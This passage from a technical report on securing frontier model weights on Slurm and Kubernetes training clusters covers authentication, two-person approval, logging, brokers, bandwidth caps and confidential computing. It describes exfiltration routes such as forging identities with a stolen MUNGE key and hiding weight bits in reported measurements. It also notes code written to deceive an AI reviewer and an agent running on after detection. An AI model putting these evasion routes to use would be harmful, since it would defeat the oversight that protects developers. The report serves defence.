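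| Certificate manager | 25.05 | Nodes can obtain and renew their own certificates | User identities depend on the shared key |

Of these, the file with several keys is probably the most useful in an emergency, because administrators can add a new key, make it the default and let the old one expire. Each entry has an identifier and may have an expiry date, but no field that SchedMD lists restricts a key to particular users. A thief who copies the file from one node can still impersonate any user until the keys in it expire or are replaced.

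This option requires Slurm's own authentication, and Wickberg warns that a site can't safely switch while jobs are running. A developer should therefore switch before a long training run begins rather than wait until it suspects a theft.

*Slurm BoF SC25* (Wickberg, 2025) lists optional encryption of all Slurm traffic as a feature of version 25.05. According to SchedMD's *TLS*, the controller, the records database and the web interface each need their own certificate and private key. Only the service that owns a private key needs access to it, so someone with root access to a compute node can't use a key found there to pose as the controller over an encrypted connection.

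Compute nodes can have their own certificates too. In the example in SchedMD's *TLS Certificate Manager*, each node sends the controller a unique token with its certificate request, and the controller checks the token before signing. The node accepts no Slurm requests until it has its certificate. Administrators have to deliver the token securely, ideally after boot. The example also keeps the certificate authority's private key on the controller, which SchedMD advises against in production. With the key there, anyone who took over the controller could issue certificates for any machine.

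TLS encryption may cause practical problems. In *How to make TLS and PMIx v4 work together*, Shamov reported that the software that connects a parallel job's processes stopped working properly when TLS was on. His site at the University of Manitoba also had to give the controller four times as much memory and processing power after upgrading to Slurm 25.05, though his message doesn't establish that encryption was the cause. A developer should test TLS with full-size jobs before relying on it.

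The signing key for JSON Web Tokens can already be kept off the compute nodes. In the setup described in Canonical's *Key rotation*, it goes only to the controller and the database, but the general authentication key still goes to the login nodes, compute nodes, database and web interface. Jacobsen's summary of versions 25.11 and 26.05 mentions no replacement for the general key, and the next major version is due in November 2026.

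Until Slurm changes this, the best remedy is to run two clusters with separate keys. The example developer could give the training run its own controller, database and login nodes, and mount the checkpoints only on that cluster. The 160 employees outside the project group would have no accounts on the training cluster. If one of them became root on a node in the general cluster, they could forge any identity there but would have no credentials for the training cluster. The drawback is that the developer could no longer lend idle training nodes to other teams without reinstalling them.

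A stolen key would still let someone impersonate any of the 40 members inside the training cluster. The members can already read the checkpoints, so a member who stole the key would gain little extra access, but she could make it look like a colleague had stolen the checkpoints.

### Limiting what one administrator can do

Alam and colleagues planned for around 20 administrators. Each has a separate administrator account with a hardware key, and at least one other person confirms their identity before the account becomes active. Administrator roles expire after a limited time, and no role gives root access to every service.

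The example developer could divide the work similarly. Separate groups would manage Slurm, the storage, the identity service and the logs, and nobody would belong to more than one. The scheduler administrator described earlier could then no longer both change the nodes' scripts and delete the evidence.

She could still change the scripts, so important changes need two people:

1. An administrator proposes a change to Slurm's configuration or to the scripts that slurmd runs as root.
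2. A second administrator reviews the exact text and approves it with a hardware key.
3. A separate program checks the approval and installs the change. No administrator can edit the live files directly.

The humanities cluster in Graz already handles account changes in roughly this way, so the method doesn't require a large staff. The program that installs the changes becomes a target for attackers, so changes to it need the same two approvals. For emergencies, the developer can keep a root login that works only when two people use their keys together.

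Suppose there are 20 administrators, each with an illustrative 0.5 per cent chance per year of turning against the company or losing control of their account. The chance that this happens to at least one of them in a year is about 10 per cent. If an attack needs approval from two administrators, the chance that it happens to at least two is 1 − 0.995²⁰ − 20 × 0.005 × 0.995¹⁹, or about 0.45 per cent. These figures assume that the risks are independent, but an intruder who took over a machine that several administrators use might get both approvals at once.

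The draft NIST overlay gives little help here. It includes separation of duties (AC-5) and restrictions on who may change a system (CM-5), but adds no advice on applying them to clusters. It also omits all the controls in NIST's full catalogue that require two people to authorise an action.

Under control AC-6(5), administrators with root access should use a separate account for ordinary work, but they may schedule maintenance jobs as root. A developer with private weights should disallow root maintenance jobs by turning off root's jobs in Slurm, because an attacker could forge root credentials. The program that installs approved changes can do the maintenance instead.

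The draft also lets system administrators into the storage zone, as long as they authenticate again when required. The example developer should go further and give nobody permanent access to the checkpoint servers. An administrator who needs to repair one would request temporary access, perhaps for an hour, and a second person would approve it. Backup software is also a risk because its account can often read everything. Guo and colleagues accept that clusters can't back up all their data, so the developer could exclude checkpoints from the general backup and copy them through a separate, approved procedure.

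### Sending the logs elsewhere

Isambard-AI collects its security logs in a different cloud account from the one that handles logins. The university's central computing staff manage the programs that forward logs from the jump hosts and login nodes, and an outside company watches for threats around the clock. A cluster administrator therefore can't erase the forwarded copies just by deleting files on the cluster.

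Newer Slurm versions make such copies easier. Jacobsen explains that version 25.11 can send job details to an outside system when a job starts as well as when it ends. It also gives every run of a job an identifier that Slurm never reuses. Ordinary job numbers repeat when a job restarts, which can confuse an investigation of a training run that has crashed many times. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), added scheduler audit logs to its managed Slurm service, which can send database logs to separate storage. The developer still has to keep its Slurm administrators out of that storage.

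A scheduler administrator could turn off the export of job records, so the log team should receive an alert if records stop arriving while the nodes are still busy. Guo and colleagues warn that nodes without disks can't store their logs while the central log service is down. An intruder might disable that service first.

Logging should also start before the manufacturer installs the machine. On Derecho, the installation team erased the local logs at least once, and Matthews does not know whether anyone broke in during those months.

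The draft's logging priorities are poorly suited to protecting weights. Under AU-3, the management zone should get the most detailed logs, followed by the access zone, the storage zone and finally the compute nodes. This limits the volume of logs, but a thief would read checkpoints from storage, often while using a compute node. The developer should make an exception for checkpoint files and have the storage servers record each time someone opens one. If each of the 1,000 nodes opened one file per restart, ten restarts a day would produce only 10,000 records. A compromised node could supply a false user name, but the record would still show which node made the request.

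### How the hardened cluster scores

The table assumes that the developer makes all these changes, including the split into two clusters.

| Requirement | Result | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Second approver | Partly met: two people approve configuration changes and administrator access | Nobody approves a member's job that copies a checkpoint |
| 4. Node containment | Fails within each cluster, but the damage no longer spreads from one to the other | Root on one training node can still forge every identity on the training cluster |
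| 6. Independent log | Mostly met for logins, administrators' actions, job records and checkpoint reads | Root on a node can falsify anything that node reports from then on |

An attacker can still take over a session after the user has logged in. Malware on a member's laptop can send commands through her open SSH connection without her having to touch the hardware key again. An attacker with root on a login node can do the same to anyone working there, including people who use tools such as tmux to keep programs running after they disconnect. Guo and colleagues recommend those tools because they let a site log out inactive users without stopping their programs.

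Making users authenticate again at set intervals would limit how long a hijacker could use a session, but it can interrupt downloads and debugging. According to the draft, clusters often never ask users to authenticate again and rely on measures such as screen locks, which don't stop malware. The developer can require a new touch of the security key for an administrator's approval, but can't easily require one when a member opens a checkpoint, because the Linux kernel checks only the member's user ID and groups.

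Anyone with root access to a compute node can also read the memory of any job running there, including loaded model weights, no matter how securely the job's owner logged in.

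## Keeping weights out of reach of the people who submit jobs

Even with stronger logins and divided administrator powers, every member of the project group can still copy the weights, because a job has the permissions of the person who submits it. A developer can separate a job's permissions from the researcher's by letting researchers propose runs but not start them. A separate program, called a broker here, submits the approved runs under a machine identity that no person can use. The researchers receive measurements of the run instead of its files.

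Besides using a machine identity, the developer has to control which code runs, who gets the decryption keys and what leaves the cluster.

### A run from proposal to result

Suppose a member of the example developer's project group wants to resume training with a different learning rate.

1. She tests the change on the general cluster with a small model, then proposes the run. Her proposal names an exact version of the code, its settings, the starting checkpoint, the number of nodes and the measurements she wants.
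2. A colleague reads the change and approves it with a hardware key. The approval covers only that version.
3. A build service assembles the program from the approved code, with a fixed version of every library, and signs the result.
4. The broker checks the approval and the signature, then submits the job to Slurm under the machine identity.
5. Slurm queues the job and chooses the nodes as usual.
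6. Each node proves to a key service that it started from an approved system image. The service checks that the node is running the approved job and sends it the key to the checkpoint.
7. The program trains the model and saves new checkpoints in encrypted form. They belong to the machine identity.
8. A gate at the edge of the cluster forwards the agreed measurements in a fixed format and blocks everything else.

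Slurm still decides where and when the job runs, but it can no longer give anyone access to the weights. A scheduler administrator or someone with a stolen MUNGE key could submit a job under the machine identity. The job would get compute nodes but no decryption key, because nobody had approved and signed its code. Either person could still cancel or delay the real run.

This protection fails if the nodes still fetch the scripts that slurmd runs as root from the controller, where an administrator can edit them. The training nodes have to take those scripts from the signed system image instead.

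The developer now has to trust the people who maintain the broker, the build service, the key service and the system image. These programs are much smaller than a training codebase and change less often, so two people can realistically review every change. At SL4, RAND also calls for at least 24 hours between proposing and approving any change to the code that controls access to the weights. With that delay, an intruder who took over several employees' machines could not propose and approve a change overnight.

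### A partial precedent on Slurm

*A Secure Workflow for Shared HPC Systems* (Nolte, Sarmiento Sabater and colleagues) describes a similar arrangement at GWDG, a computing centre in Göttingen. The arrangement is for researchers with sensitive data, and it was designed on the assumption that an attacker can become root on any machine open to users.

A researcher encrypts her data and software on her own computer before uploading them to the cluster. She sends the keys to a separate server, then encrypts and signs her batch script, which contains a token for collecting the keys. Slurm queues the script like any other. The job runs on a locked-down node without SSH access. The node checks the signature, decrypts the script and uses the token to collect the keys. Each token works only once, so if a thief has already used it, the real job fails and exposes the theft.

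Nolte and colleagues ran a ten-second test job 1,000 times with these steps and 1,000 times without them. The steps added 6.63 seconds on average, which hardly matters for a job that lasts hours. Encrypted storage had a larger effect. On GWDG's shared filesystem, it cut the speed at which a node wrote large files from 2.8 to 0.6 GiB per second, and the speed at which it read them from 2.2 to 0.6.

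On the example cluster, each of the 1,000 nodes saves 14 GB of the checkpoint. If the storage could keep up with all the nodes, encryption at GWDG's speeds would lengthen a save from about 5 seconds to 22. A run that stopped to save every half hour would lose about 1 per cent of its time. The loss might be smaller on newer systems, since encrypted writes reached about 80 per cent of normal speed in a test that used a newer Linux kernel and kept the files in memory.

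GWDG's system protects a researcher's data from everyone else, and the researcher holds the keys. A model developer would have to change the system so that the broker signs the script and the key service creates the keys without the researcher seeing them.

Extending the system to a training run would take more work. Nolte and colleagues built it for single-node jobs and left larger jobs for later. The design also relies on keeping the image server secure, because the system image contains the private key that decrypts the scripts. Matthews found that ordinary users on Derecho could download its system image from a compute node.

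### Interfaces that make copying difficult

RAND suggests three kinds of copy-resistant interface for SL3:

| Interface | What a researcher can do | What hinders copying |
|---|---|---|
| Certified functions | Call functions that the security team has reviewed | The functions don't return the weights |
| Capped environment | Run any code on the weights | Results leave slowly, for example at 400 KB per hour |
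| Isolated network | Run any code and see unlimited output on site | There are no outside connections, and no storage devices may enter or leave |

For fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, RAND sketches two certified functions. One runs a researcher's inputs through the model and returns the final layer's outputs. The other accepts gradients for that layer and returns the gradients for the inputs. The researcher can calculate her own loss between the two calls, so she can experiment with training methods without reading the weights.

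Such functions are hard to certify. A function that returns one weight by its position reveals almost nothing in one call, but a program can call it a trillion times. RAND also warns against letting a researcher run the model with any loss function and see the result, because she could write one whose value reveals a chosen weight.

The capped environment is more flexible. RAND reasons that a person can't read more than about 100 bits per second, so a researcher who only wants to look at results doesn't need a fast connection. RAND assumes the example model has an effective size of 200 GB, which would take 57 years to extract through one connection capped at 400 KB per hour.

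A brokered run resembles a certified function, but the code under review is an entire training program that changes constantly, so reviewers can't examine it as closely as a few short functions. RAND expects popular machine learning platforms would fail a strict review at SL4 because they depend on so much other software. A developer therefore also needs a cap on output in case the reviewers miss something.

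### A cap around the whole cluster

The SL5 draft applies the cap to everything that reads the weights. Under Thiergart and colleagues' rules, the example developer's training nodes, checkpoint storage and scheduler would all sit inside a weight enclave, where researchers would have no login nodes. Signed jobs and training data could enter quickly, but hardware would limit how fast anything could leave. RAND suggests using cables with limited bandwidth, which an administrator can't speed up by changing a setting.

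The time to steal the weights is their size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. The example model's weights are 2 TB, or 16 trillion bits, so copying them at 1 gigabit per second takes 16,000 seconds, or 4.4 hours.

| Outbound limit | Full weights (2 TB) | Four-bit copy (500 GB) | RAND's effective size (200 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gb/s | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | 27 minutes |
| 10 Mb/s | 18.5 days | 4.6 days | 1.9 days |
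| 1 Mb/s | 185 days | 46 days | 18.5 days |
| 25 kb/s | 20 years | 5 years | 2 years |

The last row is roughly RAND's suggested SL4 limit of 5 per cent of the weights' size per year.

The longer a theft might go unnoticed, the lower the limit has to be. OpenAI's procedure could let an agent continue for about an hour after its behaviour was first detected. In that hour, it could send 450 GB at 1 Gb/s but only 4.5 GB at 10 Mb/s. The University of Bath learned of its intrusion eight days after the presumed start. In eight days, an intruder could send 864 GB at 10 Mb/s, which is more than a complete four-bit copy. At 1 Mb/s, the intruder could send 86 GB, less than half the effective size. If an insider could work unnoticed for a year, the limit would have to be closer to 25 kb/s.

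Thiergart and colleagues don't specify an exact limit. RAND limits the data leaving the completely isolated networks it describes for SL5 to 50 GB per month across all routes. That would allow 200 GB in four months, but RAND also wants several people to review and approve each extraction.

A low limit would cause problems for some legitimate work. If each of the 1,000 nodes reported 100 four-byte measurements every ten seconds, the total would be 320 kb/s, about 13 times the strictest limit in the table. A program inside the enclave could reduce this to 320 bits per second by first averaging the measurements across all nodes. Thiergart and colleagues recommend this kind of processing and also suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave.

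Reinforcement learning with tools is harder because the model's commands have to leave the enclave to reach the machines that run them. If 10,000 agents each wrote 50 tokens per second, at about four bytes per token, they would produce 16 Mb/s. Sending only the commands might reduce this to 0.8 Mb/s, if commands made up 5 per cent of the text, but that would still be more than 30 times the strictest limit. The developer could move some tools into the enclave, but only signed code is allowed there, so the code that the agents wrote would have to run elsewhere.

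Under the draft, each enclave must be in one building or site, and no network may directly connect two enclaves, so the finished model also has to be moved to another enclave by a different route. Thiergart and colleagues would have staff carry large amounts of data on encrypted drives. They acknowledge that this could make it infeasible to train one model across several data centres. One speculative alternative is to exchange gradients by courier once a day.

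### Anthropic's bandwidth controls and two-person approval

Anthropic has introduced early versions of two of these controls. In a May 2025 report on the safeguards it had put in place for ASL-3, the third level of its own safety scale, Anthropic described "preliminary" limits on how fast data can leave the environments that hold the weights. It called these limits more experimental than its other security measures.

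Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that stealing the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult. It does not publish the speeds, so outsiders cannot place them in the table above. It says the work has already helped its security staff, because they had to find out what data was leaving, and why, before limiting it.

The other control requires any employee who needs access to the weights to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get another person's approval at the time of the request. The access then expires automatically. This control meets the second-approver requirement for that access and makes a single stolen account less likely to expose the model.

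However, two-person approval does not enforce the copy limit. Anthropic's system approves a person's access for a limited time, whereas a broker approves a particular piece of code and gives the person no access. An employee with a convincing reason could misuse her access before it expired, and only the bandwidth limit or another control could then stop her.

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does not cover attacks by "sophisticated insiders", meaning anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. All 40 members of the example developer's project group would qualify. When it announced the safeguards, Anthropic said it would keep working on protection against such insiders.

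Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* shows how uncertain the next step, an isolated network, is. In May 2026, the company was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. In October, it reported that it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to find out how much isolation would reduce productivity. It had put little effort into the physical security such a network would need, but planned to move some systems that run finished models into isolated environments soon. Those systems run a more stable set of programs than a training cluster, so they are a sensible place to start.

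### Releasing keys only to verified machines

Encrypting the checkpoints protects them against a stolen disk or a false user ID, but not against someone with root access who reads the decrypted weights from a node's memory.

Confidential computing is meant to keep people who submit jobs from reading the weights, even if they gain root access. The processor sets aside a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose contents root can't read. The chip also contains a secret key, which it uses to sign a record of the software that started on it. In a check called remote attestation, the key service compares this record with a list of approved versions and releases the key that decrypts the weights only if they match. The check shows that the machine started correctly, but not whether someone has since found a bug in the approved software.

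RAND reports an overwhelming consensus among its experts that confidential computing is important, but sets strict conditions for it. The key that encrypts the weights must never leave the protected area, only audited and signed code may run there, and that code must not be able to output the weights. The hardware must also resist physical tampering.

These conditions suit a model used only for inference. A training program has to save the weights, and after a crash different machines may need to load them. The developer would have to relax the rule about keys so that the key service could pass one from a verified machine to its replacement. The service could limit the exposure by using a different key for each node's share of the checkpoint, so that an attacker with root on one node could decrypt only 14 GB of the stored 14 TB. Some training methods would still bring the rest of the model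 through that node's memory.

Current GPUs don't meet all of RAND's conditions. Thiergart and colleagues name several gaps in the hardware on sale when they wrote their draft in March 2026:

- **Dependence on the CPU.** NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs rely on a protected environment in the machine's main processor to isolate their memory and check their code. A weakness in that processor could therefore expose the weights on the GPU.
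- **Physical attacks.** Manufacturers don't claim to protect against someone who opens the machine and probes its components.
- **Combinations of approved operations.** The host machine tells the GPU which operations to perform. An attacker who controls the host could combine several harmless operations into one that copies the weights out.

The last gap affects the requirement that code be approved, because signing operations individually doesn't control the order in which they run. Thiergart and colleagues consider two remedies promising. The GPU's firmware could accept operations only in an approved sequence, as in Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024 that also removes the need to trust the main processor. Alternatively, engineers could merge the operations into larger blocks and check that no combination of blocks leaks data. This needs no help from the manufacturer but may complicate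 the software.

It isn't clear how much these measures would slow a training run. Thiergart and colleagues give no figure, and they list the feasibility of these checks for training as an open question. They also want to encrypt all data travelling between GPUs, and a large training run moves data between them constantly. A test on a single GPU would not show the slowdown from this encryption, so a developer should measure it on a full-size job before relying on the technology. Better hardware will take years, and the draft advises developers to talk to manufacturers while the chips are still being designed.

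### Debugging a run without seeing the weights

If a node fails but the program is sound, the broker can restart the same approved version from the last checkpoint, and the person on call doesn't need permission to read that checkpoint. The developer can therefore share the night shifts among many people, instead of relying on the small group who could restart the run before.

Waiting for approval of code changes delays the run more. Suppose ten faults a month each stop the run until a correction has been written and approved. If approval takes an hour, all 1,000 nodes stand idle for ten hours a month, or 1.4 per cent of the time. If it takes 24 hours, the run loses a third of the month. RAND's 24-hour delay covers only the code that controls access to the weights, so the developer should keep that code separate from the training program. The developer should also have two reviewers for the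 training program available at all times.

Investigating the fault is often harder than approving the correction, because a researcher can't open a session on a node in a weight enclave and look at the numbers in memory. What she can do instead depends on the fault:

- If the program runs out of memory or combines arrays of the wrong size, she can usually reproduce the crash on the general cluster, using random numbers in place of the weights. Faults that appear only on 1,000 nodes may need a test run on the training cluster, again with random numbers.
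- If the model suddenly stops improving, random numbers won't help. She can run approved diagnostics that report the average, the largest value and the number of invalid entries in each layer. For 100 layers this comes to about 1.2 KB. A tool that let her print any part of any layer would be much more useful, but it would also let her copy the model piece by piece.
- If the diagnostics don't explain the problem, she may need direct access on an isolated network. RAND considers this promising for the most flexible work, but expensive and hard to expand.

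The last option would break the SL5 draft's rule against interactive coding. A developer aiming at SL5 would have to write, test and sign every new diagnostic, even during an emergency.

Researchers have good reason to worry about the delay, but little public evidence shows how large it is. Anthropic built its prototypes partly to measure the loss of productivity, but its roadmap gives no figure. If the loss is large, staff will press for exceptions, and each exception gives someone a way to read the weights. In 2025, Anthropic listed reducing the exceptions and bypasses to its controls among its next steps.

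### Leaks through approved code

A signed program can still leak weights, because a signature only shows who approved it. An insider could hide weights in the measurements her program reports. A number stored in four bytes has about seven significant digits, and few people would notice if the last ones were wrong. If the program hid 12 bits in each measurement, the 1,000 nodes in the earlier example could leak 120 kb/s. At that speed, leaking 200 GB would take about five months.

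The output gate can make this much slower. Averaging the measurements across the nodes would leave 120 bits per second, and the same theft would take more than 400 years. The gate could also round each measurement to three digits, which would remove nearly all the hidden data. Error messages need similar treatment, because a program can put any text in them. The gate could forward only an error code and the line number of the fault, and keep the full message inside.

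AI agents can propose changes much faster than human reviewers can read them. Anthropic already uses its Claude models to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers may write code specifically to deceive an AI reviewer. For programs that can read the weights, at least one approver should therefore be a person who did not work on the change, and an agent should not count as the second approver.

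RAND's experts disagreed about whether output limits prevent theft at all. The arithmetic supports the limits for a model as large as the one in the example, if they cover every route out and staff investigate unusual traffic. The case is much weaker for small models. A 40-billion-parameter model compressed to four bits per parameter takes up 20 GB, which could be copied out in two days at 1 Mb/s. RAND accepts that limits may stop being workable if much smaller models become dangerous.

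A thief may also be able to use the model's outputs instead of its weights. Thiergart and colleagues include outputs among the assets to protect because a competitor could train an imitation on them. One gigabyte of text holds roughly 250 million tokens and takes little more than two hours to send at 1 Mb/s. A bandwidth limit that would delay the theft of the weights for months would barely slow the theft of outputs, so the gate also has to restrict how much output each researcher or agent can take out.

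## Replacing the batch scheduler

A broker can give training jobs their own identity on Slurm, but the developer has to build it. Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs software in containers across many machines, already separates the person who requests a job from the account the job uses. Several frontier developers train models on Kubernetes, so replacing Slurm is a realistic option.

### What frontier developers use

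OpenAI began running Kubernetes on Amazon's cloud in 2016 and moved to Microsoft's Azure in early 2017, according to *OpenAI*, a case study from CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes. Microsoft's *OpenAI masters scale with Kubernetes on Azure* (2018) reports that OpenAI's largest cluster had more than 2,500 nodes by January 2018. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) says the company's research clusters still used Azure and Kubernetes in June 2024.

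Anthropic runs its Claude models on Amazon EKS, a managed Kubernetes service, according to AWS's *Amazon EKS enables ultra scale AI/ML workloads with support for 100K nodes*. AWS News' *Under the hood* (2025) dates the launch of EKS's support for 100,000-node clusters to July 2025. Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, an automatically generated account of a conference talk, adds that Anthropic trains Claude on EKS using its own scheduler, Cartographer. Amazon also uses EKS for its Nova models.

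Meta wrote its own scheduler, MAST, and Google runs its internal services on Borg, an in-house system similar to Kubernetes.

| Developer | System | Date of the account | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Kubernetes on Azure | June 2024 | Whether its newest clusters work the same way |
| Anthropic | Kubernetes on Amazon's cloud | 2025 | Which jobs and people can read the weights |
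| Amazon | Kubernetes on its own cloud | July 2025 | Which jobs and people can read the weights |
| Meta | MAST | July 2024 | How Meta protects checkpoints |
| Google | Borg | May 2024 | Whether Gemini models train under Borg's security rules |

Some AI companies still use Slurm. In *System architecture*, Lockwood calls it a myth that AI developers use Kubernetes while supercomputing centres use Slurm. His notes, which draw partly on job adverts, list Microsoft AI as using Kubernetes and Black Forest Labs as training models on Slurm and serving them on Kubernetes.

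The popularity of Kubernetes isn't evidence that it protects weights. AWS promotes its largest Kubernetes clusters as a way to speed up innovation, cut costs and keep a free choice of tools. OpenAI's head of infrastructure told CNCF that the company used Kubernetes "mainly as a batch scheduling system". A developer can use Kubernetes this way and still let every researcher run any program, as on Slurm.

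### OpenAI's architecture in 2024

By 2024, OpenAI had put several checks between a researcher and the weights. Staff log in through Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, which assesses the risk of each new session and looks for unusual logins. Kubernetes roles then limit what each person may do on the cluster, and admission policies restrict the privileges and network access of jobs. Jobs can connect to an outside destination only if it is on an approved list. For some higher-risk tasks, OpenAI adds gVisor, software that handles many of a container's system requests itself, so fewer reach the machine's kernel.

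The storage that holds the weights needs separate permission. A researcher requests it through a service called AccessManager, more than one person has to approve it, and it expires unless renewed. Staff who can't find the right role tend to ask for one that is too broad, so OpenAI also built GPT-4 into AccessManager to suggest narrow roles, though people still review the request.

This meets the second-approver requirement for access to storage, which the example cluster fails completely. It doesn't meet the copy limit, because OpenAI describes no cap on what an approved researcher can read. The list of approved destinations would stop her from sending a checkpoint to an unknown server, but it might not stop her from using an approved service where she had a private account. OpenAI also mentions no limit on how much she could send. It may have other defences, since it deliberately withholds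 details of its monitoring.

OpenAI requires several people to approve changes to the code that runs its infrastructure, but it describes no such rule for research code. It also allows exceptions where research needs them and compensates with other controls. An outside consultancy and an internal team have tested the environment by attacking it, though OpenAI doesn't publish what they found. Two years later, the company still had to isolate its agents' code more strongly.

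### Google's check on code

Google's internal system deals more directly with unapproved code. Google (2019) introduced Binary Authorization for Borg as a defence against insiders and people who steal employees' credentials. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, explains how it works:

1. An engineer changes a program, and at least one other engineer reviews the change.
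2. An isolated build system compiles the program. It signs a record of the source code, libraries and settings that went into it.
3. Someone responsible for the service asks Borg to run the program under the service's identity.
4. Borg's controller checks the job against a policy for that identity. If the job passes, the controller gives it a certificate, which it uses to prove its identity to databases and other services. If not, Borg refuses to start the job, even though the person asking has permission to run the service.

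By default, the policy also covers the options that someone types when starting the program. Otherwise, a user could copy the weights by having a reviewed training program save its checkpoints to a location of their choice. At least once a day, another process checks for running jobs that no longer meet their policies.

In an emergency, an engineer can bypass the check by giving a reason. Google then keeps a snapshot of the code and alerts its central security team and the service's owners. That suits a service that has to come back online quickly, but a thief could finish sending out the weights before anyone responded. A four-bit copy takes 1.1 hours to send from the example cluster at 1 gigabit per second. A developer should therefore require two people for any bypass that gives access to the weights.

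Google makes another exception that affects training more. It acknowledges that human review before launch doesn't suit the iterative development of machine learning code, and it uses alternative controls there but doesn't describe them. So the best-documented system for approving code at a frontier developer leaves out much of the work researchers do on a training cluster.

The exception may matter less for the main training run, which uses much the same program for months, and people can review the occasional change. Most rapid experiments can use small models, which don't need the protected checkpoints. A developer could apply Google's full procedure to the main run and relax it for the experiments.

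### Meta's global queue

MAST addresses scale rather than security (Choudhury, Wang et al., 2024). Meta's staff used to choose a region for each training job by hand, which left some regions overloaded while others had idle GPUs. MAST puts all the jobs into one global queue. Schedulers in several regions evaluate where each job would fit best, and the region with the best plan runs it. In the most overloaded region, demand for GPUs from high-priority jobs fell from 2.63 times the supply to 0.98 times.

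MAST distinguishes between teams only to decide whose job runs first and how many machines each team may use. Choudhury and colleagues don't discuss who may read a checkpoint or what code may run, though Meta may well have such controls elsewhere.

Meta's system automatically copies training data between regions so that jobs can run in more places, which increases storage use by about 75 to 125 per cent. A developer that copied checkpoints in the same way would have more copies of its private weights to protect.

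### One job through Kubernetes

Suppose the example developer has moved to Kubernetes, and a member of the project group wants to resume training from last night's checkpoint.

1. **Request.** She logs in through the company's identity service and sends a job description to the API server, the part of the control plane that receives all requests. The description names a container image, the command to run, the number of nodes and a service account called "trainer". A service account is an identity for software rather than for a person.
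2. **Permission check.** The API server looks up her roles. They let her create jobs in the training namespace, a section of the cluster with its own permissions. They don't let her read the passwords stored there or open a command line inside a running container. Kubernetes refuses any action that no role allows.
3. **Admission check.** Policies now examine what she wants to run. They can refuse an unsigned image, an unapproved command or a container that asks for root powers on the node.
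4. **Queue.** The job waits until enough GPUs are free. Lockwood describes an add-on called Kueue that holds back the containers until then.
5. **Launch.** An agent on each chosen node starts the container and gives it a short-lived token for the trainer account. The training program presents this token to the storage service, which returns the checkpoint.

Admission policies can also correct a request instead of refusing it. *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services* (Watson, Kawafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy used on Isambard-AI that adds a network isolation label to groups of containers when an add-on creates them without it.

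On Slurm, a job would open the checkpoint under the researcher's own user ID, so she would need access to the checkpoint herself, which she doesn't on Kubernetes. A site can add a kind of admission check to Slurm by writing a plugin that inspects each job script at submission. But a job that passes still runs as the researcher, and she can read the same files without submitting a job.

This works only if the storage checks the token. If the developer kept its old shared filesystem and mounted it on every node, root on any node could again read the checkpoints under a member's user ID.

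The table shows how far Kubernetes helps with each of the six requirements.

| Requirement | What becomes easier | What the developer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Copy limit | Researchers can start jobs without permission to read the weights | Make the storage check tokens, and control the code that uses the trainer account |
| 2. Approved code | Admission policies can insist on signed images | Review the code, and stop approved programs from loading other code |
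| 3. Second approver | Little, because one permitted person can start a job | Add an approval service such as OpenAI's |
| 4. Node containment | Each node can have its own credentials instead of a shared key | Keep powerful service accounts off ordinary nodes |
| 5. Outbound limit | Network policies can block unapproved destinations | Cap the volume with separate hardware |
| 6. Independent log | The API server can record every request under a person's name | Send the records elsewhere, and log reads at the storage |

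Replacing Slurm with Kubernetes would most improve the containment of a compromised node. On the example Slurm cluster, an employee outside the project group who became root on one node could steal the MUNGE key and impersonate any user. On a well-configured Kubernetes cluster, he would get only the credentials of that node and of the containers running on it. Those wouldn't include the trainer account's credentials if the developer kept training jobs on separate nodes.

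Replacing the scheduler helps less within the training run. Every node in the run has a token for the trainer account, so root access on any one of them may be enough to fetch the whole checkpoint. The developer would still need something like a separate decryption key for each node's share of the checkpoint.

### What replacement leaves unsolved

Cluster administrators can undo most of these protections. Someone with full rights over Kubernetes can switch off an admission policy, start a job under the trainer account or give herself a new role. Her position is much like that of a Slurm scheduler administrator, so the developer has to divide her powers in the same way. With a managed service such as EKS, the cloud company runs the control plane, so the developer also has to trust some of that company's staff.

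Very large clusters increase the harm a rogue administrator could do. AWS encourages customers to combine training, fine-tuning and inference in a single cluster of up to 100,000 nodes. This can save money because GPUs move easily between tasks, but it also puts all of that work under one control plane. Splitting the work between two clusters with separate administrators would limit what a rogue administrator could reach.

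Containers isolate jobs imperfectly because all the containers on a node share its Linux kernel. A kernel bug can let a program escape its container and become root on the node. Using gVisor or giving each job its own virtual machine makes escape harder. A training job that fills whole nodes has no other users' containers beside it, but it probably shares each node with monitoring and storage software. If one of those programs has broad rights over the cluster, an attacker who escapes the container can use those rights.

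Service accounts can also grant too much access. Unless a policy prevents it, anyone who can create a job in a namespace can run it under any service account there. If a developer put everyday experiments and the main training run in the same namespace, any experiment could run under the trainer account and read the weights.

The hardest problem is controlling which code runs with access to the weights. Suppose all 40 members of the project group may start jobs under the trainer account, and the admission policies check only that containers don't request root privileges. Any member can then submit a container with a script that copies the checkpoint, and the storage system will allow it. The risk from disloyal members and stolen accounts is then the same as on Slurm.

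Signing images is also not enough, because an approved image usually contains Python, which will run any script that someone passes to it or leaves in a directory it can read. The developer needs a rule like Google's, which covers the command and its settings as well as the program. Once the developer can enforce that rule, it has built most of what a broker does on Slurm.

Some developers run Slurm inside Kubernetes, using tools such as SUNK from the cloud company CoreWeave or Soperator from Nebius. Kubernetes starts long-lived containers that hold Slurm's daemons, and researchers submit jobs to Slurm as before. Kubernetes checks the identity and contents of these containers when they start, but it doesn't track the individual jobs that Slurm later launches inside them. Those jobs run under the researchers' user IDs, and Slurm's shared key is still in the containers. If an attacker steals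 the key, Kubernetes may still keep them out of other parts of the cluster. This makes the setup a convenient way to give each project its own Slurm, but it doesn't stop a member of the training project from copying that project's checkpoints.

### Fast networks bypass the usual rules

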